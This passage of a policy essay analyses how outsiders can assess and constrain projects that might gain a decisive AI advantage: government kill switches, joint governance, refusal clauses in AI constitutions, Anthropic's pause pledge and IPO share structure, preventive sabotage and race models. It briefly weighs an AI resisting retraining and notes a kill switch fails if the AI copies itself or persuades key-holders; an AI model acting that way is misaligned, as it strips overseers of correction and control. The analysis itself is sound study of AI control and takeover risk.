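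The most promising idea, which his paper mentions only in a parenthesis, is for governments to hold digital keys that let a certain number of them, acting together, remotely disable critical AI hardware. Suppose seven governments each held a key and any three could switch the chips off. No single government could sabotage the project, and the host government could not stop three others from acting. Unlike a lawsuit, the switch wouldn't need a court. But it would work only if the project couldn't remove it, copy the AI to other chips, or use the AI to persuade five key-holders not to act.

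### A share of the command

Governments could also run the project together. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, suggest Intelsat as a model. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global communications satellite network. The United States began with a majority of the votes and later lost it, so a technological leader has at least once joined an institution that it would not always control. The United States might join a similar AI project with weighted votes when it would refuse one in which every country had an equal say.

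The voting rule determines whether the other members share command. If the United States had 52% of the votes and a simple majority decided everything, its partners would have seats and information but no power to stop it. If training a new model or using one militarily required two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need at least one partner's support for each decision. The partners would have reason to reject anything that endangered them. Countries outside the project would have no such protection, and the members might agree to dominate them together.

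The host country's physical possession of the AGI is a more serious weakness. A satellite network is useful mainly if other countries connect to it, whereas a host government that seized an AGI could use it alone. If the model weights and the chips were all in Nevada, the president could send soldiers to the data centre and ignore the vote. The partners would be safer if the AI could run only with several countries' keys, and safer still if the chips were spread across the member countries. Both measures slow the project, and its leaders will be tempted to drop them if a rival is close behind.

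A purely national project could divide command inside one government. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make an American government project safer, but does not endorse one. Her strongest proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system more permissions. Development would stop at fixed checkpoints until the project had made a positive case that continuing was safe. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

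She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for complainants so they stay anonymous. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

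These measures would make a secret takeover harder, because more people would have to know about a new model before anyone could use it. But they mainly address losing control of the AI. The warnings go to the board and to officials in the executive branch, who might themselves be planning to misuse the AI. Plans for an internal power grab are one item on a list that also covers stolen model weights and foreign military threats. Congress could repeal the board's authority, and a president could defy the board if the AI took his orders without checking for its approval.

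Foreigners would have no seat on the board, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan from the start for a decisive advantage that it could use without violence and without taking away adversaries' sovereignty. She calls this very difficult, and says that if it proves impossible, the project should be willing to put diplomacy first. The plan would be useful, but foreign governments would have to trust the United States to follow the plan after it no longer needed to.

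### What the AI itself would pursue

All these arrangements leave people in command of the AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed an AI that no one would command. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. Nesov's distinction between what people choose now and what they would choose on reflection comes from the same line of thought.

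Yudkowsky gave the programmers no special weight in this calculation, for several reasons. He argued that building the AI first gives them no right to hijack humanity's future. Their present moral views are probably wrong in ways they can't see, as the views of people in earlier centuries were, and an AI built around those views would preserve the mistakes. If the first AI served only its makers, every group would also have a reason to fight over who built it. He asked readers to imagine terrorists building the AI, and argued that anyone who wouldn't want them to extrapolate only their own wishes should accept the same rule for themselves.

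In the example of the two states, the weaker one had a reason to attack because the winner could take everything. If a binding commitment made both states certain that either side's AI would weigh everyone equally, neither would lose much by letting the other finish first, and both would have less reason to hurry.

That certainty is very hard to get. A narrow project could announce that it was building Yudkowsky's AI and then build an obedient one, and outsiders would have to detect the difference with imperfect methods for auditing models. Even honest builders would have to turn a description that is mostly metaphor into a working system. People's wishes might not agree on enough to guide the AI, and two ways of extrapolating them might give different answers.

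If the builders succeeded, the arrangement would survive a decisive advantage better than any treaty, because it would bind the AI that held the advantage. But the builders also couldn't revoke it if they had made a mistake. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome beforehand and veto it, but not change it. This would limit what that person could gain from corruption, but everyone else would have to trust their judgement about the whole future.

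### AI that refuses to help

A more modest approach is to build AI that follows most instructions but won't help anyone seize power. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that would-be tyrants have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can check it, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids a few things, including helping with an extreme and illegitimate seizure of control.

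The constitution also asks Claude not to resist if Anthropic decides to retrain it or shut it down. Claude may object, but may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic's reason is that Claude's training might have gone wrong without anyone noticing, and people need to be able to correct it. This seems sensible with today's methods, but it means Claude should not resist even a retraining that removes its refusal. Resisting retraining would make an AI harder for a plotter to corrupt, but would also prevent people from easily fixing its flaws.

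OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, addresses power grabs less directly. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI promised not to let its models be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. Users and the businesses that build products on the models can't override the rules at the highest level of authority, but OpenAI can change them by rewriting the document.

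Both companies publish their texts, so outsiders would notice if an important sentence disappeared, but they would find it much harder to notice if a model's training no longer matched the text. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A coup is most likely to involve a model that few people can use, and the public rules may not apply to that model.

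Even so, a chief executive whose AI refused to help would have to commission a new version. That would take time and, as long as people still do some of the training, involve other people.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and other legal scholars argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them not to, and that this matters most for agents with government power. They warn of "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes for their principals without fear of punishment. A legislature would write the laws and courts would interpret them, so a company couldn't exempt its own AI by editing a document.

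This protects citizens better than it protects foreigners, because a country's laws may allow its government to attack or coerce other states. A leader with a compliant legislature could also change the law before giving the order. Somebody would also have to check that the AI followed the law, which again requires access to the training process.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can easily withdraw a voluntary rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company's safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic had presented this as a way of tying its growth to its ability to manage the risks. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

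Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company also promised to publish more, including regular reports on the risks of its models.

Critics replied that a commitment to pause is valuable mainly when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and that Anthropic had removed its commitment as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

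Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a claim about consequences, since a lone pause might achieve little, and the company had never promised to ignore new evidence. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, so the critics are right that the original promise offered less protection than it appeared to. People noticed the change because Anthropic announced it, and nobody outside the company could have prevented it. The new reports let outsiders see more of what Anthropic is doing, but the company can change its mind again just as easily.

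A project that might produce a singleton could give its company a decisive advantage, which would be the biggest lead possible. Under the revised condition, the case for pausing would then apply to the company in full, but nobody could make it pause.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei made a new promise that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, published a few weeks earlier. He concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Amodei may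 have meant only that Anthropic won't release a system it considers unsafe. He didn't say what threshold would trigger a pause or who could enforce one.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion and could have given outside investors the power to push the company towards quick profits. The company arranged its shares to prevent this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which almost completely separate financial stakes from control over decisions.

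| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few limited matters |

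The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their job is to help the company balance profit against its public mission. The trust already had the right to choose four of the seven directors before the listing (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The founders' guaranteed majority on other votes is new. Together, the trust and the founders can choose the whole board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A shares won't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

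So the listing protected Anthropic from its new investors by strengthening the control of seven people who already ran it. Four of them can decide how to cast the founders' votes. If no majority agrees, those votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' votes.

The trust is the main check on the founders. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace most of the directors, who supervise management. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily business. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The trust's share could become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, but loops, writing shortly before the filing, presumed that the trust's governing agreement let a large majority of shareholders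 dissolve the trust. That agreement wasn't public at the time, so outsiders couldn't check who could remove the trust, which is the most important fact about this safeguard.

Some of the changes do help outsiders. A listed company must publish regular accounts and describe its risks, and investors can sue it for misleading them, which makes its statements about money and ownership more credible. But The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations, which would normally have to be independent.

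The founders' special share can also expire. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share for nothing. That pace is normal for corporate law, but if AI were speeding up research tenfold, about fifteen years of progress would happen in those 540 days. Mowshowitz expects the founders' control to last well beyond the point when Anthropic itself expects a radical acceleration.

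## How an outsider should structure doubt and choose a response

Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure how its founders would use a decisive advantage, and the same will probably be true of any project that gets close to one. Other governments and companies will have to act while still in doubt. They can at least organise that doubt so their choice doesn't depend on how much they like the people in charge.

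### Working through one project

Kestrel, an invented company, says it is building superintelligence for everyone's benefit. It is headquartered in a friendly democracy and wants help from the government of a smaller country.

The smaller country's officials should start by splitting the claim. For the result to be good for people in general, Kestrel's leaders have to mean what they say, they have to go on meaning it once they have a decisive advantage, and nobody else can take control from them. If the officials put these chances at 60%, 70% and 80%, each one assuming that the parts before it are true, the chance of all three is only about 34%. (This leaves out the chance of a fatal technical mistake, which needs its own estimate.)

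The officials should base those figures on Kestrel's incentives and structure, preferably before they read its mission statement. The founder holds 60% of the votes, the host country's army is the biggest customer, and four people can change the AI's standing instructions. The main reason for the 70% is that the charter lets the board dismiss the founder. The host government could seize the company, so the last figure is 80% and not higher.

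Next, the officials write down which events would change their minds, and by how much. They have to do this before the events happen, because afterwards a suspicious official will dismiss any inspection as a stunt, and a friendly one will dismiss any change to the charter as routine. They agree that a clean inspection would make them more confident that the leaders are sincere. If the board lost its power to dismiss the founder, they would cut the second figure from 70% to 50%.

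Kestrel then publishes a glowing report by an auditor that it hired and guided around the building. The officials think 95% of sincere projects could produce such a report, but 80% of insincere ones could too, so their confidence in the leaders' sincerity rises only from 60% to 64%. A month later Kestrel lets in government inspectors, who choose which rooms to enter and which employees to interview, and they find nothing wrong. If 90% of sincere projects and 30% of insincere ones would pass this inspection, confidence rises to 84%, and the overall chance of a good result rises to 47%.

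In the spring, the founder uses his votes to abolish the board's power to dismiss him. He says he is protecting the mission from a hostile investor, which may be true. The officials still apply the cut they agreed on, and the overall chance falls back to 34%. They now know far more about Kestrel and have better reason to think its founder sincere, but they should be no more confident than they were at the start about how things will turn out.

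How much proof the government needs depends on what Kestrel asks for. Kestrel wants to sell software to the country's hospitals, build a data centre there, and persuade the government to close its own AI programme and rely on Kestrel's. The government could cancel the software next month, and it could cut off power to the data centre, at least while Kestrel still needed that site. But it could not rebuild a research programme in time if Kestrel pulled far ahead. At 34%, it might reasonably accept the software, accept the data centre with conditions, and refuse to close the programme.

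Bombing Kestrel would also be hard to reverse, so the officials would need strong proof for that too. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that national leaders have special obligations to their own citizens, but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. She thinks catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit.

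### Doubting too much

Some officials will think that Kestrel is hiding something if it refuses inspectors, and that it has staged a show if it admits them. They can't consistently count both against Kestrel. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that Kestrel has a broad aim, and that it is equally likely to refuse or admit inspectors. If a refusal would lower the chance of a broad aim to 30%, admission must raise it to 70%, because the two figures have to average 50%. An official who thinks the inspection is worthless shouldn't count a refusal against Kestrel either. And if no evidence could reduce officials' suspicion, an honest project has no reason to open up. Iraq's leaders concluded that they had no reason to do so when they came to expect sanctions whatever they did.

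Officials should also discount accusations from rivals. A competitor that wanted the same power would accuse Kestrel of seeking world domination whether or not this was true, so officials learn about as little from the accusation as from Kestrel's own promise. Documents that the competitor hands over could be worth much more, if officials can check them. Officials might also ask whether the accuser would accept the same inspections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may be right about the national interest, but his company would benefit from both.

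People also tend to direct their doubts mainly at foreigners. Rendall and colleagues describe an American narrative that a race with China is already under way, and quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The same habit exists in China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research which found that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, by treating private companies' capabilities as an extension of the American state's.

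Officials can test themselves by imagining a company with Kestrel's charter, customers and promises in a country they dislike. If they would give that company 10% rather than 34%, they should be able to name the facts that explain the gap. Weaker courts or a censored press would be good reasons.

A country's own citizens also have reason for doubt. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that democratic checks and balances would probably not survive an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign armies. In the 2009 discussion, wedrifid was willing to bet that at least one of the American armed services would try to take over a public singleton project before it was finished, even without foreign interference.

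Some critics think any discussion of superintelligence is a concession to the people who want to build it. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, object to treating superintelligence as inevitable because this presents a political choice as a fact that policy has to work around. They also argue that the subject suits AI companies, since their profits are safe if the AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore look responsible by studying the distant danger while avoiding accountability for the harm it does now.

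This argument has some merit, since a company that warns that its product could rule the world is also advertising the product. When a claim benefits the speaker, that is a reason to discount their word, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. The argument about profits also overlooks that an AI that stays under control could be very profitable while giving its controllers far too much power. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. They want people to examine issues such as imbalances of power between companies, governments and the public, and these issues cover much of what an outsider needs to know about Kestrel.

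Their complaint about false precision is harder to answer. A precise number can hide how little is known, and Kestrel's 34% is not a measurement. It is useful because it shows that the officials' conclusion depends heavily on whether the board can dismiss the founder, but officials who forgot where the number came from would be better off without it.

### The six responses of 2009

In the comments on PhilGoetz's post, DanArmak listed six things that an outsider could do about a secretive group building a singleton.

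| Response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Stop the group by force | Others can start again, and the group's allies may retaliate |
| Conquer it and use its technology to build one's own singleton | Everyone else now has to doubt the conqueror |
| Conquer it, publish everything and let anyone join the work | The conqueror could break this promise after winning |
| Ignore it | The project may succeed |
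| Defend it against attackers | The outsider has to be confident that its aim is broad |
| Compete with it, secretly, openly or somewhere in between | Both sides have a reason to hurry |

DanArmak thought that anyone who chose to compete would need a very good reason not to conquer the group, because the winner would take everything. He predicted that most people, governments and armies would choose one of the first two responses. He wrote that letting somebody else build a singleton is "a total, extreme, irrevocable surrender of independence". The only credible alternative wedrifid saw was that a group might ignore the project because it expected its own system to take off first.

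*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay, supports the prediction with a thought experiment. The creator of a powerful AGI is about to switch it on, and it will faithfully carry out the creator's values. First, everyone on Earth visits the creator, one at a time, hears what is about to happen, and gets a gun they may use to shoot the creator without punishment. The essay guesses that the creator would be dead before the hundredth visitor, because people disagree so deeply about how to live that many would see even a well-meant AGI as an attack.

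A commenter replied that the same argument would condemn industrialisation. The commenter added that if one company built an AGI that served only itself, another would sell one that served its customers, and people would buy that one. Such competition is reassuring only until one company has a decisive advantage.

Governments also differ from the visitors because the other side can retaliate. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for preventive war and concludes that its probability is low in absolute terms. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. It seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*), but did not attack then either.

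Leaders might behave differently if they shared DanArmak's premise that the winner takes everything. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises they ran for the research organisation RAND on the American government's response to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is modest evidence, because an exercise carries none of the risks of a real war, but it suggests that belief in a decisive advantage strongly affects how leaders respond.

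Many leaders may doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely, but notes that influential people there seem more likely than their American counterparts to have this doubt.

DanArmak's prediction therefore looks wrong for most powerful groups today, and more plausible for a government that became convinced a singleton was months away. So far, the strongest states and companies have mostly chosen to compete, but this is weak evidence because none of them has faced a rival that close to creating a singleton. His list also leaves out bargaining. The group in his scenario refuses inspection, but a government able to bomb it could first demand access.

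### What an inspection is worth

Let an outsider value a broad outcome at 80, a narrow one at 10 and opposition to the project at 40. (Opposition is worth less than a broad outcome because it is costly and loses the benefits.) If *p* is the chance that the outcome will be broad, support is worth

80*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 70*p*,

which is more than 40 when *p* is above 43%. The officials in the smaller country would have supported Kestrel at 47% and opposed it at 34%, so the vote on the charter would have changed their decision.

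An inspection lets the outsider choose after learning more. Suppose one costs 3 and is always right. The outsider then supports every broad project and opposes every narrow one, which is worth

80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) − 3 = 37 + 40*p*.

This is the best choice if *p* is between 7.5% and 90%. Outside that range, the outsider is already sure enough not to pay.

Real inspections make mistakes. If this one passes every broad project but also half of the narrow ones, a narrow project is worth 25 on average, halfway between 10 and 40. The inspection is then worth 22 + 55*p*, and it is the best choice only when *p* is between 33% and 80%.

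| Chance of a broad outcome | Support | Oppose | Perfect inspection | Inspection that misses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 33.0 |
| 34% | 33.8 | 40.0 | 50.6 | 40.7 |
| 47% | 42.9 | 40.0 | 55.8 | 47.9 |
| 85% | 69.5 | 40.0 | 71.0 | 68.8 |

At 34%, the flawed inspection is barely better than opposing the project outright, while the perfect one is better by more than 10. The outsider should therefore be willing to give up quite a lot to get better inspectors. Sending the same inspectors back with the same methods would help much less, since they would probably miss the same things.

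The example also shows why irreversible choices need more proof. If the outsider could withdraw its support in time to still get a value of 30 from a narrow project, supporting the project would be better than opposing it when the chance of a broad outcome was above 20%. If support were irrevocable and a narrow project had a value of −100, the threshold would be 78%.

Opposition could turn out worse than the example assumes. If it meant war with a nuclear power and was worth only 5, the outsider would do better to give in even to a project it knew to be narrow. Inspections also take time, and a year-long inspection is useless against a project that needs six months.

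### Sabotage and preventive attack

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The proposal leaves almost no room for trust. A rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it, so a promise to use it kindly doesn't affect the decision to attack. States would begin with espionage, and could then steal model weights or covertly degrade training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The last step would be a wider conflict. A project could put its data centres underground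 for protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on the same grounds. Satellites would easily spot the site, and China would not wait for the United States to succeed. But they also see the threat of sabotage as a way to get inspectors in, because it would give a state with ordinary data centres a reason to show that they were ordinary.

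Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that AGI development takes place inside commercial clouds, which makes it extremely hard to monitor or respond to. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But the same unpredictability could lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

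RAND has studied when leaders would launch a preventive attack. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes RAND's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Distrust affects the last of these by making conflict seem inevitable, as in the example of the two states dividing their gains, so reassurance could make war less likely even if nobody's capabilities changed.

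*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND paper that Clark discusses, finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, a country with AGI might be more dangerous to the countries trying to catch up than they are to it. Outsiders considering an attack on an AGI project may therefore be dealing with people who are considering an attack on them.

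RAND suggests dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones, so that an attack would achieve less. This conflicts with sabotage deterrence, which requires each side to remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Hardening would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also protect a project that was trying to dominate everyone. People who mainly fear a war started in panic should prefer RAND's advice, while those who mainly fear a successful monopoly have reason to keep the data centres exposed.

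### The race and the terms for stopping it

Distrust can also do harm without anyone attacking, because it makes developers careless. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that each choose a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of care. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, is 1 if the team thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

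Suppose that two teams know the leader is ahead by *d*, and that the leader takes care *s*. The follower could overtake by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*, and this is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore hold back only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a care level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the care level can rise to 0.4, and if enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be as careful as possible. Believable evidence of a broad aim would make everyone safer, because a rival who doesn't dread losing has less reason to neglect safety.

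Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it must give up to win. Outsiders who demand openness should probably ask more about who controls a project and what it is for than about how far ahead it is.

Conditional cooperation means holding back as long as the other side does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 80 to each of two states, racing alone is worth 60, racing when the other also races is worth 30, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 80*q* and racing is worth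 30 + 30*q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above 60%. If each state put that chance at only 50%, both would race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would gain more by racing alone than by mutual restraint, and would race however much it trusted the other. RAND (2025) studied the race between the United States and China in these terms. Each country could race for fear of handing the other a decisive edge, or both could decide that the risks outweigh the benefit of being first. If leaders think that winning could also destroy them, the situation looks more like a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

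Verification can solve a trust dilemma much more easily, because it only has to raise *q* above the threshold. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stay separate from the rest of the economy. That may have been more plausible in 2024. If ordinary commercial models can do much of the research, as Anthropic's seem increasingly able to, inspectors could struggle to tell the two apart.

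Reassurance doesn't have to be complete either. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They accept that a rival who was certain the United States would get such an advantage, and would want to abuse it, would be very hard to reassure. But a real rival would probably doubt several things at once. If it put the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 60%, the chance that the United States would get one at 50%, and the chance that it would then abuse it at 40%, the overall danger would be 12%. Measures that halved the last figure would reduce it to 6%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. (The percentages are invented.)

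Other strategies try to rely less on rivals' intentions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to build resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race or anyone slows the race down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is useful even if every promise is false, though it may not be enough against a decisive advantage.

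Cooperation may also need to be backed by force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows "Protective Actions", including narrowly targeted airstrikes, against a state that builds superintelligence after diplomacy has failed. They made this explicit so that nobody would misjudge the consequences, and they say that any attack should stop once the threat has gone. Other members would have to check that it had stopped, because a state that had just destroyed its rival's data centres might have the lead itself.
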